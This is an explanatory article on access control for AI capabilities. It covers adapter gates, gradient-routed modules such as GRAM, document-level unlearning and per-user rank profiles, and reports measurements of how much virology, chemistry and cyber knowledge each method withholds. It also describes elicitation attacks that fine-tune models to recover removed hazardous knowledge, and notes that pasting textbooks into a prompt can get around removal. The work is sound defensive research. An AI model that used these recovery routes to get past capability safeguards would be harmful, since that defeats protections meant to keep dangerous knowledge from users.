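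An account record is usually the better choice for a provider that runs the server itself. It also shows who made each request, whereas a shared key shows only which group it came from. The server can use both by checking the account and then inserting the key, so that users never hold it. Shaaban and Elmahallawy likewise suggest checking users' roles before the request reaches LOCKET.

### Adapter calls during denied requests

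Choosing the right adapter setting for a request doesn't guarantee that the server applies it. Huang and Singh checked this for a LoRA adapter they had trained as a comparison for their private experts, using the same tool-use data and almost the same number of parameters, about 151 million. The adapter changed three matrices in each of the 128 public experts in each of two layers of the Qwen model, for a total of 768 pairs of A and B matrices.

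They put this adapter behind a gate that was supposed to switch it off for denied requests. They gave each of the 1,536 thin matrices a hook, a piece of code that records every use of the matrix. They then ran the same 200 test requests with the gate open, closed and open again.

| Run | Recorded calls | Success on 75 tasks that required a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 2,887,794 | 72.0% |
| Deny | 1,225 | 54.7% |
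| Recovery | 2,887,794 | 72.0% |

The allow and recovery runs produced byte-identical outputs. The closed gate stopped nearly all calls, but 0.042% of the number made in the allow run remained, so the adapter failed the non-participation test.

Huang and Singh don't explain the remaining calls or say whether they changed any answers. A complete use of an adapter calls A once and B once, but the total of 1,225 calls is odd, so at least one call can't have been part of a complete pair. This might mean that the switching or the counting was faulty.

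The audit covers one gate in one program, which the researchers added after their main experiments. It shows that an operator shouldn't infer that nothing ran just because the switch was off, but it doesn't show that LoRA adapters in general keep running after being switched off.

If the server never loads an adapter, the model should never call it, because it has no A or B to use. If the adapter is loaded but switched off, every part of the program that could call it has to check the switch. A provider could send denied requests to a separate copy of the model that never loads restricted adapters, but this requires extra hardware. If authorized and denied requests share a batch, the adapter has to be in memory, so the server should select the authorized rows before calling the adapter. It should log rows as well as calls, as with private experts.

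Counting calls also misses an adapter that an operator has merged into W, because every request then uses it without a separate call. An auditor can rule this out by comparing the fingerprint of W with that of the original model.

### What remains when the adapter is off

Switching off an adapter withholds only what the adapter added, as with private experts. In Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments, LoRA adapters raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP, which covers hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, by about 11 percentage points on average. Denying access to those adapters would remove that gain but leave the base model's existing knowledge in place.

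To withhold virology this way, a provider needs a base model that lacks knowledge of the subject, for example because the provider filtered virology out of the base model's training data and trained only the adapter on it. Private records are easier to withhold because a public base model normally hasn't been trained on, say, a hospital's patient files.

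## Confining a capability to removable modules during pretraining

A provider can make sure that a closed gate withholds virology by filtering the subject out of the base model's training data. Alternatively, it can include virology in pretraining, the long first stage of training, and control which parameters learn from the virology texts.

Ordinary pretraining spreads knowledge through the whole network. After each batch of texts, the training program uses gradients to adjust every parameter, so a virology paper in the batch changes the attention and MLP blocks throughout the model.

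Suppose a correct prediction about a virus needs a score of 10, and the model computes the score by adding c, from its shared parameters, to m, from a removable module. Both start at zero. Raising either one reduces the error equally, so ordinary training raises them together and stops at c = 5 and m = 5. Removing the module then leaves a score of 5. If the program freezes the shared parameters on every virology text, training ends at c = 0 and m = 10, and removing the module leaves a score of 0. If it freezes them on half of those texts, c grows half as fast as m, and training stops at about c = 3.3 and m = 6.7.

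### From domain experts to masked gradients

*DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to give each kind of text its own parameters. It replaced every MLP block with eight experts, one each for sources such as medical papers, court opinions and product reviews. During training, each document ran only through the expert for its source. Switching off an expert in the smallest model raised average perplexity on that expert's kind of text from 18.2 to 28.5, compared with 30.6 for a model that had never trained on such text.

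In DEMix, every training document also updates attention and the token vectors, which all the experts share. Gururangan and colleagues therefore acknowledge that removing an expert doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten the content. DEMix also has no shared MLP block, so the expert for a rare subject has to learn ordinary English separately, from very little text.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, controlled learning separately from computation. Every part of the network can help to predict a text, and a mask then determines which parts learn from it. Training programs compute gradients backwards, from the loss L towards the input. For a value v inside the network that feeds into later values u, gradient routing changes the usual rule to

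∂L/∂v = Σᵤ α₍ᵥ,ᵤ₎ · ∂L/∂u · ∂u/∂v

The weights α depend on the text. Setting them all to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 prevents the model from learning anything from the text through that connection.

Cloud and colleagues tried this on virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed twenty tokens, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, where a neuron is one entry in the longer vector inside an MLP block. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts, but by even more, 1.94, on general educational text. The researchers repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text, then imitated an attacker by training it on two virology texts. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology, but only 0.03 above on general text. This is useful for a provider that wants to publish one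 model without virology. But a server can't run repair training every time a gate closes, so the method doesn't control access for each request.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents Selective Gradient Masking, a method that trains the rest of the model to work without the removable parameters. During training on text labelled as general, the method sets the removable parameters to zero. On text labelled as the unwanted subject, the whole model runs, but training updates only the removable parameters. On unlabelled text, training updates all the parameters.

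The method was tested by removing biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. The removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. After this part was deleted, the model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning on a half-biology mixture to get back to the biology loss of an ordinary model. A model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles also needed 350 steps. A model treated with RMU, which scrambles a finished model's internal representations of a subject, needed only 50. The method also raised general loss by as much as training an ordinary model with about 5% less compute would.

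### How GRAM trains its modules

Selective Gradient Masking gives a provider two versions of a model, one with a given subject and one without it. Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects that a provider can switch on or off independently. They call the method gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). AE Studio, a software and research company, developed GRAM with Anthropic and published it in July 2026.

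GRAM keeps a large core MLP block in every layer and adds a small module for each restricted subject. The output of the layer is

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

E₁ is the core block, and its switch m₁ is always 1. The other Eᵢ are the modules, and each of their switches mᵢ is 0 or 1. The label on the data sets the switches during training, and the provider sets them afterwards. No router chooses modules from the text.

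For training, the core is everything outside the modules, including attention and the token vectors. Each batch contains either core text or text on one restricted subject.

| Batch | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Core text | The core, plus one random module with probability p_cr | Everything that ran |
| Virology text | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, the core with probability p_as |

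Roland and colleagues call p_cr core robustness and p_as auxiliary spread. A third setting, the auxiliary factor p_af, multiplies how often batches on a restricted subject appear. With a factor of 3, virology batches appear three times as often as they would based on virology's share of the data.

In the 800-million-parameter model, p_as was 0.5 and p_af was 3 for virology. When this model trains on a batch of virology papers, each layer passes every token's vector through both the core block, which has 6,400 neurons, and the virology module, which has 640, and adds their outputs. The modules for cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code stay off. The training program computes the next-token prediction loss and its gradients, then updates the virology module and, in a randomly chosen half of such batches, the core as well.

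Simplified accounts leave out this last step. The core learned from virology text about 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 times as often as it would have in ordinary training, but the main text of Anthropic's post says that only the virology module is allowed to learn from virology text while the general weights are frozen.

This need not defeat the purpose. The module learns from twice as many virology batches as the core does, and whatever it learns leaves less error for the core to correct. In the example with a target score of 10, training would only reach the same end point sooner if virology batches were more frequent, with c still at about 3.3.

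Roland and colleagues measured the trade-offs between settings on a small model. When the core never learned from restricted text, the model forgot a subject most thoroughly once its module was off, but it did worse on core text and on the subjects it was meant to keep. Raising p_as improved performance on both but weakened forgetting. With p_cr at 0, the core performed well alone but worse with a module switched on, because the modules had never taken part in predicting core text. With p_cr at 1, the core came to depend on a module and did badly without one. Values between 0.2 and 0.5 worked well for p_cr, and values between 0.3 and 0.5 worked well for p_as.

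### Measuring performance in units of training

Roland and colleagues report most results as compute ratios. They first train a baseline, an ordinary transformer that learns from all the data, and record how its loss on each subject falls over time. They then ask how far into its training the baseline had reached the same loss as the model they are testing. If s(ℓ) is the number of steps that the baseline needed to reach loss ℓ, then

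compute ratio = s(ℓ_model) / s(ℓ_baseline)

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. If a model without virology ends with the virology loss that the baseline had after 5,300 steps, its compute ratio on virology is 0.53. To find this matching step, s, the researchers fit a curve of the form L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α) to the baseline's losses. They can extend the curve past the end of training, so a model that beats the baseline gets a ratio above 1.

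A ratio of 0.5 can correspond to a small difference in loss, because loss falls quickly at first and slowly later. If α were 0.1 and s₀ were 0, the baseline's loss halfway through training would be only about 7% higher than at the end. A ratio of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the model knows half as much or answers half as many questions correctly.

Each method gets four scores. The core score covers general text, the retained score covers restricted subjects that are switched on, and the forgotten score covers those that are switched off. For the fourth, the researchers try to bring the forgotten capabilities back, which is called elicitation, by fine-tuning the model on a small sample of each forgotten subject and then measuring it again.

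They compared GRAM with four main alternatives:

- Data filtering trains a separate model from scratch for each profile and leaves out the forgotten subjects.
- LoRA on a filtered base trains one model on core text, freezes it and adds an adapter for each subject.
- Full fine-tuning starts in the same way, but then copies the model for each subject and trains all of the copy's parameters.
- MaxEnt is an unlearning method. It takes a model that has learned everything and trains it to be as uncertain as possible on the forgotten subjects.

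### Stories with removable topics

The first experiment used two million computer-generated children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four topics their own modules and trained a model with 26 million parameters. They tested five profiles, one with every module off and four with a single module on. The table shows averages over these profiles and three training runs.

| Method | Core | Retained | Forgotten | Forgotten, after elicitation |
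|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM came very close to data filtering on all four scores. Elicitation reversed almost all of MaxEnt's forgetting. DEMix showed the most forgetting, but only because it had learned so little overall.

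Even the filtered models had a forgotten score of 0.78. A story about aliens is mostly ordinary English, which a model can learn from other stories. The score also varied widely by topic. With all four modules off, GRAM scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines but 0.90 on stories about bygone eras. In one sample, a boy hears a strange whirring outside his house. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

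Adding more modules did little harm. As the number of restricted topics rose from 4 to 20, the core score stayed near 0.88 and the retained score near 0.9, while the forgotten score stayed between 0.65 and 0.74.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The second experiment trained 800-million-parameter models on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The researchers processed the general papers in the core data in the same way as the restricted ones, so that a difference in scores would reflect the subject and not the formatting.

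For elicitation, Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens per subject, trained for up to 200 passes, and kept the best result. The scores come from their project page, and training compute is measured relative to one baseline run.

| Method | Core | Retained | Forgotten | Forgotten, after elicitation | Training compute | Full models to serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 5 | 5 |
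| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 1 | 5 |

Full fine-tuning performed about as well as GRAM and LoRA for the same training compute, but it needs five separate models. GRAM's four modules add 49 million parameters each, about 197 million in total.

LoRA did as well as GRAM or slightly better on every score except the core, where the difference was within the margin of error, so the case for GRAM here depends on cost. Restricted capabilities were a little easier to elicit from GRAM than from models trained on filtered data. GRAM did better than those models on retained subjects, which Roland and colleagues attribute to learning across domains, since each filtered model saw at most one restricted subject. GRAM's more frequent batches on the retained subjects may also have helped.

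The forgotten scores behind the average vary widely by subject. When only the virology module was on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. LoRA's scores followed the same pattern. A model presumably learns a good deal about cybersecurity from general code and papers, but very little Lisp. If each subject's score hardly changes between profiles, the published averages imply that GRAM scored about 0.69 on virology with the virology module off. The anonymous user's model would then predict virology papers as well as the baseline did two thirds of the way through its training.

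### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, increasing the data in proportion to model size, from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens. They tested one profile, with virology on and the other three subjects off. Each cell shows the forgotten score before and after elicitation.

| Parameters | Data filtering | GRAM | LoRA on a filtered base |
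|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 → 1.05 | 0.70 → 1.09 | 0.65 → 1.02 |
| 200 million | 0.54 → 0.79 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.53 → 0.78 |
| 800 million | 0.49 → 0.58 | 0.49 → 0.61 | 0.48 → 0.57 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 → 0.45 | 0.42 → 0.45 | 0.41 → 0.44 |

With all three methods, larger models forgot more relative to the baseline. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which carries over from core text, while larger ones also learn details that only the restricted texts contain. Roland and colleagues point out on Anthropic's research blog that larger models were still better at the forgotten subjects in absolute terms. A provider worried about what users can do with the answers therefore also needs to measure absolute performance.

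The elicitation scores fall partly because the attack gets weaker as the models grow. The attacker had half a million tokens per subject at every model size, which was about a fifth of the subject's training data for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. An attacker whose data grew along with the model would probably recover more.

At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's retained score jumped to 1.51, from between 0.94 and 1.02 at every smaller size. Roland and colleagues trace this to a change in the training program. Large batches don't fit into memory, so the program processes them in parts and adds up the gradients. In the smaller runs, all the parts of a batch followed one routing decision. This weakened the modules' learning, so the researchers used restricted batches more often to compensate. At 5 billion parameters, they fixed the weakness by routing each part separately, but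 kept the extra restricted batches.

A single test at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. The same change raised the retained score from 0.75 to 1.11 but lowered the forgotten score only from 0.70 to 0.69. The anomaly is therefore little reason to doubt the forgetting results, but GRAM's retained scores don't show a reliable trend with model size. The results for 2 and 5 billion parameters also come from one run each.

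### Where GRAM and LoRA differ

One GRAM model with four modules can serve all sixteen profiles. The main experiments never switched on more than one module at a time, so Roland and colleagues also tested the 800-million-parameter models with all modules on.

| | GRAM, virology only | GRAM, all four on | LoRA, virology only | LoRA, all four on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
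| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

The adapters interfered with each other, as in the experiments by Jayaraman and colleagues and by Fleshman and colleagues. GRAM's modules interfered much less, although no training batch had used all four together. The researchers have no firm explanation. The shape of the modules is probably not the reason, because GRAM gave similar results in a separate test that replaced its small MLP blocks with adapters. A plausible cause is that GRAM's core is trained while modules switch on and off, whereas LoRA's base is trained without adapters and then frozen.

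The methods also differ in how they handle unlabelled text. No provider can label trillions of tokens perfectly, so Roland and colleagues hid the labels of half the data from models with 400 million parameters. Data filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled text as core text, while GRAM switched on and updated the core and every module. The researchers also made GRAM's core block slightly smaller and its modules much smaller than before.

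| Method | Core | Forgotten | Forgotten, after elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

GRAM's lead over data filtering shrinks from 0.25 to 0.09 after elicitation, which means much of the extra forgetting was easy to reverse. The labels were missing at random, but a real classifier would tend to miss unusual texts, such as a virology method described in a paper about farming, and GRAM's modules might miss them too.

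These two experiments are the main evidence for choosing GRAM over LoRA. In an earlier conference abstract, which covered models of up to 2 billion parameters, Roland and colleagues made the stronger claim that GRAM preserved capabilities better than LoRA. In the main test of the July paper, where they tuned LoRA's mix of training data, the two methods performed about equally. The comparison evidently depends on how well each method is set up.

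### The absorption effect

Cloud and colleagues proposed that unlabelled text does so little damage because of an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled virology texts first builds useful features in the virology module. When the model later reads an unlabelled virology text, the module is on and already predicts much of it correctly. Little error remains, so the shared parameters learn little of the same material. In the example, once the module supplies 9 of the 10 points, an unlabelled text leaves only one point for all the parameters to share.

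This also explains why the module has to be on while the model trains on unlabelled text. DEMix runs only one expert at a time, so unlabelled text trains the general expert as if no specialist existed. Cloud and colleagues found no absorption in DEMix.

They saw the effect with words as well. In one model they routed only the token "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. The tokens most closely aligned with that entry after training included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

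Shilov and colleagues measured absorption more directly in models trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the removable subject. Unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the parameters set aside for Spanish. In one run, the rest of the model learned as much Spanish from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, about 0.7% as many. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

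However, update size explained only part of the result, because the rest of the model still received updates of similar size from both languages. English and Spanish are also much easier to tell apart than virology and general biology. Roland and colleagues haven't directly tested whether absorption caused GRAM's advantage.

### Millions of small switches

GRAM needs a module for each subject, which would be impractical for a million subjects. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a related design, called NULLs, that can remove individual documents. Each layer of their one-billion-parameter model has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. A random number generator seeded with the article's title picks 100 sinks for each of about six million Wikipedia articles. Two articles share on average only 100 × 100 / 8,000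 = 1.25 sinks per layer.

NULLs never freezes the shared neurons. They learn from every article, but updates from other articles keep interfering with what they learn about any single one. An article's sinks face less of this interference, so a fact that appears only in that article is stored in them first. Facts that many articles repeat are stored in the shared neurons.

To remove an article, Ghosal and colleagues ran the model with the sinks of the most similar other article. The model then lost most of the facts found only in the removed article and kept those that other articles shared, much like a model retrained without the article. In a second test, they removed the Harry Potter books and then fine-tuned the model on part of the text. It relearned the books at about the same rate as a model never trained on them, while an ordinary model that had unlearned the books through further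 training recovered them within ten steps. NULLs also matched a standard transformer on four general tests, averaging 56.0% against 55.5%.

This design suits a copyright complaint or a request to delete personal data, where the model should lose one source and keep what it learned from others. It suits virology less well, because dangerous knowledge that appears in hundreds of papers would collect in the shared neurons. The provider could prevent this by treating all virology texts as a single source, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books. GRAM, which limits how often restricted text can update the core, is designed for such broad subjects.

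### Objections

Some dual-use knowledge may be impossible to separate from useful knowledge. Cell biology and genetics provide much of what a virologist needs, and a model can't lose them without becoming useless for medicine. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing a capability may harm related ones, and argue only that routing can offer a better trade-off than filtering. The Wikipedia experiment partly supports this. The model trained with Selective Gradient Masking knew less biology than either filtered model, and it kept more medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the filtered model whose training data also excluded those subjects. But if general biology alone is enough for dangerous work, neither routing nor filtering will help.

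A capable model could also learn the missing subject from the prompt, for example if a user pasted in virology textbooks and asked it to reason from them. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, as data filtering is, and recommend using it alongside other safeguards. In the discussion of a post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that removal is still worthwhile. The attacker has to find the material and pay for the model to read perhaps millions of tokens, and a provider that runs the model on its own servers can check what users paste in. Both points are reasonable, but checking what users paste in requires a request filter, which makes errors. Removal also protects less as models get better at reasoning from what they read.

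The main results for GRAM are all measurements of loss, and no experiment asked the models to answer virology questions or plan laboratory work. Loss usually predicts performance on such tasks, as Roland and colleagues say, but a small difference in loss could accompany a large difference in one dangerous skill, or the reverse. They also measured the loss on each word in a few chosen sentences. Turning a module off raised the loss mostly on technical terms such as "viral" and "fission" and hardly at all on ordinary words. This suggests that the modules hold specialised knowledge, but not that a user without them would fail at a harmful task.

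Nobody yet knows what happens to the separation after pretraining. Every model in these experiments only continues text. A commercial assistant goes through further training on instructions and human preferences, which could strengthen or erode the separation. If that training included virology answers and updated every parameter, some virology knowledge could end up in the core. A provider might route these updates too, but the experiments didn't test this. Ghosal and colleagues raise the same problem for NULLs.

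Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any production model and says it isn't sure it ever will. The largest test model had 5 billion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Roland and colleagues warn that the method would make a production training system considerably more complex. A provider also has to choose the restricted subjects before pretraining starts. If another subject later turns out to be dangerous, the shared parameters will already have been trained on it.

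## Lowering the rank of selected layers for each user

A provider can lower the rank of a finished model's own matrices, so it doesn't have to choose the restricted subjects before pretraining. Rauba and colleagues proposed this in January 2026 under the name Nested Least-Privilege Networks. Their method rewrites some of the model's matrices as sums of small components in a fixed order, rather than adding a module for the restricted subject. The gate setting determines how many components the model can use for a request.

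### Keeping the first few components

The provider replaces a weight matrix W with a product BA, where A has R rows and B has R columns. In LoRA, BA is a correction beside W, but here it takes W's place. If aᵢ is row i of A and bᵢ is column i of B, the matrix at rank g is

W(g) = Σ bᵢaᵢ, summed over i = 1 to g

For example, let R = 3 and let the input be x = (1, 2, 1).

| Component | aᵢ | bᵢ | aᵢ · x | Contribution to the output |
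|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | 3 | (6, 3, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | (0, 1, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |

The output is (6, 4, 2) at rank 3, (6, 4, 1) at rank 2 and (6, 3, 0) at rank 1.

At rank 2, every output is a mixture of b₁ and b₂, so it has the form (2p, p + q, q). No input can produce (6, 4, 2) at this rank, because p would have to be 3 and q would have to be 2, which would make the middle number 5. At rank 1, q is always zero, so the layer can produce only some of the outputs available at rank 2, and the method is named after this nesting.

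Lowering one layer's rank may not remove a capability entirely, because other layers may still supply what is missing. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that computation isn't necessarily localised, and they don't claim that any particular rank corresponds to any particular capability.

The sizes of the layer's input and output vectors don't depend on its rank, so the rest of the model needs no changes. A server could also use different ranks for different rows of a batch. But if it computed all the components for every row and then zeroed the forbidden ones, those components would still have run, as happens when a server masks an expert too late.

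### Training all the ranks together

In *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Subspace Networks for Large Language Models*, Rauba and van der Schaar (2025) developed the factorisation to save computation. A phone with a low battery, for example, could run the same model at a lower rank. They get the initial A and B from singular value decomposition, a standard method for splitting a matrix into components ordered by size.

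Cutting off the later components without further training works badly. In an image-recognition test, a network trained only at full rank was 87% accurate at that rank but averaged 48% across a set of lower ranks. When the researchers trained full and reduced ranks together, accuracy was 88% at full rank and averaged 79% at the lower ranks.

In joint training, the program runs each batch twice, once at the full rank R and once at a randomly chosen lower rank g. It then minimises

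L = e^(−s_R) L_R + s_R + e^(−s_g) L_g + s_g

L_R and L_g are the prediction errors at the two ranks, and each s is a number the program learns for that rank. For a given error, the best s makes the weight e^(−s) equal to 1 divided by the error. An error of 4 gets a weight of 0.25 and an error of 2 gets 0.5, so each weighted error is 1. Without these weights, the low ranks would dominate training because their errors are larger. The added s terms stop the program from lowering the loss by shrinking all the weights towards zero.

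The model uses the first component at every rank and the last one only at full rank, so training tends to put the most widely useful calculations in the earliest components. Rauba and colleagues trained two small language models this way on general text. Perplexity stayed fairly stable as they lowered the rank, but rose steeply when they did so without this training.

Joint training makes the reduced model as capable as possible, which is awkward for access control. A provider that wants to withhold virology needs the reduced model to be bad at virology and good at everything else.

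### One rank for the whole model

Rauba and colleagues first used the same rank throughout the model. They trained Pythia-1B on three true-or-false tasks. The model had to judge whether brackets were balanced, whether one string was longer than another, and whether a string contained "aba".

In the table, the fixed rank is the lowest rank that reached a target accuracy on validation examples. The adaptive rule starts at rank 128 and raises the rank while the model is unsure. Results for both are averages over targets of 80%, 90% and 95%, with the average rank in brackets.

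| Task | Full rank, 2,048 | Lowest rank, 128 | Fixed rank | Adaptive rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced brackets | 99% | 87% | 91% (469) | 90% (240) |
| Longer string | 99% | 96% | 96% (128) | 96% (128) |
| Contains "aba" | 100% | 76% | 92% (597) | 89% (291) |

On two of the tasks, the adaptive rule nearly matched the accuracy of the fixed rank with about half the average rank. This helps give each request no more computation than it needs, but it withholds very little capability. Pythia still judged 87% of bracket strings correctly at a sixteenth of its full rank, and Llama-3.2-1B scored at least 96% on all three tasks at the same rank. In the probe experiment on bracket strings, the ability disappeared from both Pythia's answers and its activations only at rank 64 or below.

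As the rank fell, accuracy dropped first on the hardest examples, such as long strings with deeply nested brackets. Using one rank for the whole model therefore separates requests by difficulty. But dangerous questions are not always hard for a model, and an anonymous user's homework may be harder than a question about how a virus spreads.

### Lowering the rank in selected places

Rauba and colleagues varied the rank within the model to target a subject. They adapted Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has three matrices in each MLP block, on about a billion tokens of general text. They then lowered the rank of one matrix at a time and measured accuracy on MMLU questions in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics.

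Most changes had little effect, but a few clearly lowered accuracy, and some did so mainly in one subject. The largest effects usually came from changing the last matrix in the block, which restores the vector's original length.

The researchers then looked for combinations of such changes. They listed up to 20 matrices where lowering the rank reduced the target subject's score by at least one percentage point and the other subjects' scores by at most one on average. A beam search over these matrices kept the eight best combinations found so far, tried adding one more matrix to each, and repeated this up to nine times. It found settings that lowered scores in chemistry alone, or in biology and chemistry together, with little loss in the other subjects.

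Rauba and colleagues call these results "overwhelming evidence" that selective control is feasible, but a search that tries many combinations and keeps the best-scoring ones will tend to pick some that did well by luck. Measuring how much luck raised the scores requires questions the search has never used.

### A profile for each user

Vanagas and colleagues ran such a test in September 2026. They also replaced the single rank with a profile, which sets a separate rank for each MLP matrix. Their main model, Qwen3-1.7B, has 28 layers with three MLP matrices each, so a profile has 84 coordinates. With ten rank levels at each coordinate, there are 10⁸⁴ possible profiles.

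A useful profile lowers only a few coordinates, so the researchers included such profiles in training. Half of the reduced runs lowered every coordinate to the same level, and the other half lowered one to three randomly chosen coordinates, each to its own level.

Nobody can measure 10⁸⁴ profiles, so the search begins with an estimate called attribution. Let a question's margin m be the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of a wrong one. A single backward pass gives the gradient of m with respect to a layer's output, which shows how much the margin would change if each number in the output changed slightly. Call this gradient v. The contribution of component j to the margin is then roughly

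cⱼ = (v · bⱼ)(aⱼ · x)

summed over the tokens in the question. The predicted loss at rank g is the sum of cⱼ for all the components after g. In the rank-3 example, suppose v is (0.1, 0.2, 0.3). The three components contribute 1.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so the predicted loss is 0.3 at rank 2 and 0.8 at rank 1. One pass therefore gives a prediction for every level of every coordinate.

The predictions had the right sign for 92% of the 24 test changes, but the larger the change, the more they underestimated it. Vanagas and colleagues therefore use attribution only to decide what to measure. They measure selected coordinates one at a time and run a beam search over combinations.

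The search favours profiles with high accuracy on subjects the user should keep and low accuracy on the subject to withhold. It heavily penalises a profile if a group of kept subjects loses more than one percentage point of accuracy. A profile must also keep perplexity on general text within 1.10 times that of the ungated model. To avoid choosing profiles that scored well by chance, the researchers resample the questions 1,000 times and prefer profiles that still score well in the less favourable samples.

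Attribution mattered less than measurement. Adding the coordinates that attribution recommended to those that measured best did not change the chemistry profile the search found. A search from a random list of coordinates achieved 71% as much suppression, though it needed 2.8 times as many measurements. Even a list of the coordinates that attribution rated least specific to chemistry lowered chemistry accuracy by 7.4 points. Chemistry accuracy is evidently easy to lower from many places in the model, so lowering it is only weak evidence that the search located the model's chemistry knowledge.

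### Results on unseen questions

Before measuring anything, Vanagas and colleagues split each set of questions into parts A and B. The search used only part A, and the researchers read the results on part B once, at the end. The withheld subjects were biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from WMDP. The related subjects were college biology, chemistry and computer science from MMLU, and the unrelated ones were philosophy, US history, international law and macroeconomics.

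Each cell in the table gives the fall in accuracy on part A and then on part B, in percentage points. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Subject tested | Biology profile | Chemistry profile | Cyber profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 → 3.8 | 5.2 → 3.9 | 1.6 → 3.8 |
| Chemistry | 6.7 → 4.5 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 7.4 → 4.9 |
| Cyber | 0.4 → 0.2 | −0.1 → 0.9 | 3.4 → −1.0 |
| Related subjects | −2.9 → 1.7 | −1.7 → 2.3 | −2.3 → 0.6 |
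| Unrelated subjects | 0.4 → 2.9 | 0.2 → 2.9 | −0.4 → −1.9 |
| Perplexity, relative to the ungated model | 1.09× | 1.10× | 1.12× |

On part A, the chemistry profile lowered the chemistry score by 16 points and raised scores in related subjects. On part B, it lowered the chemistry score by only 5.3 points, or about a dozen questions, and scores in related subjects fell. The cyber profile made the model slightly better at cybersecurity.

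These effects are far too small for access control. Without a gate, the model answered 65.1% of the biology questions in part B correctly. Under the biology profile, it still answered 61.3% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Under the chemistry profile, chemistry accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%.

The table also gives little sign that any profile acts mainly on its own subject. On part B, the biology profile lowered the chemistry score more than the biology score, and the chemistry and cyber profiles each lowered the biology score about as much as the biology profile did. Some of these differences are within sampling error.

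The search found no cyber profile within the fluency limit, so the researchers used the one that exceeded it least. To find out why the search failed, they lowered each coordinate alone to each of its nine reduced levels, which gave 756 settings. The strong settings within the fluency limit reduced margins on cyber questions only about 36% as much as on biology and chemistry questions.

Part of the explanation is that the model knew fewer cyber answers to begin with, so the gates had fewer correct answers to remove. When the researchers compared 87 questions per subject that the ungated model got right, gating affected cyber about as much as biology, though still less than chemistry. Cyber knowledge might also be spread across more places, or lie in attention or in the first few components, which the gates rarely remove. The experiments haven't tested these possibilities.

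### Two restrictions on one user

A provider may want to withhold both biology and chemistry from the same user. Vanagas and colleagues combine the two profiles by taking the lower level at each coordinate, which mathematicians call the meet. The higher level at each coordinate gives the join, which they use to test what several users could do together. With three coordinates and invented levels, the combinations look like this:

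| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology profile | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Chemistry profile | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Meet, one user with both restrictions | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Join, two users who pool their answers | 6 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose lowering a level can never raise accuracy on biology. The meet is at or below the biology profile at every coordinate, so the model can't do better on biology under the meet than under the biology profile alone. If the biology profile keeps biology accuracy within some tolerance of chance, so does every meet that includes it, which is what Vanagas and colleagues mean when they say that security composes.

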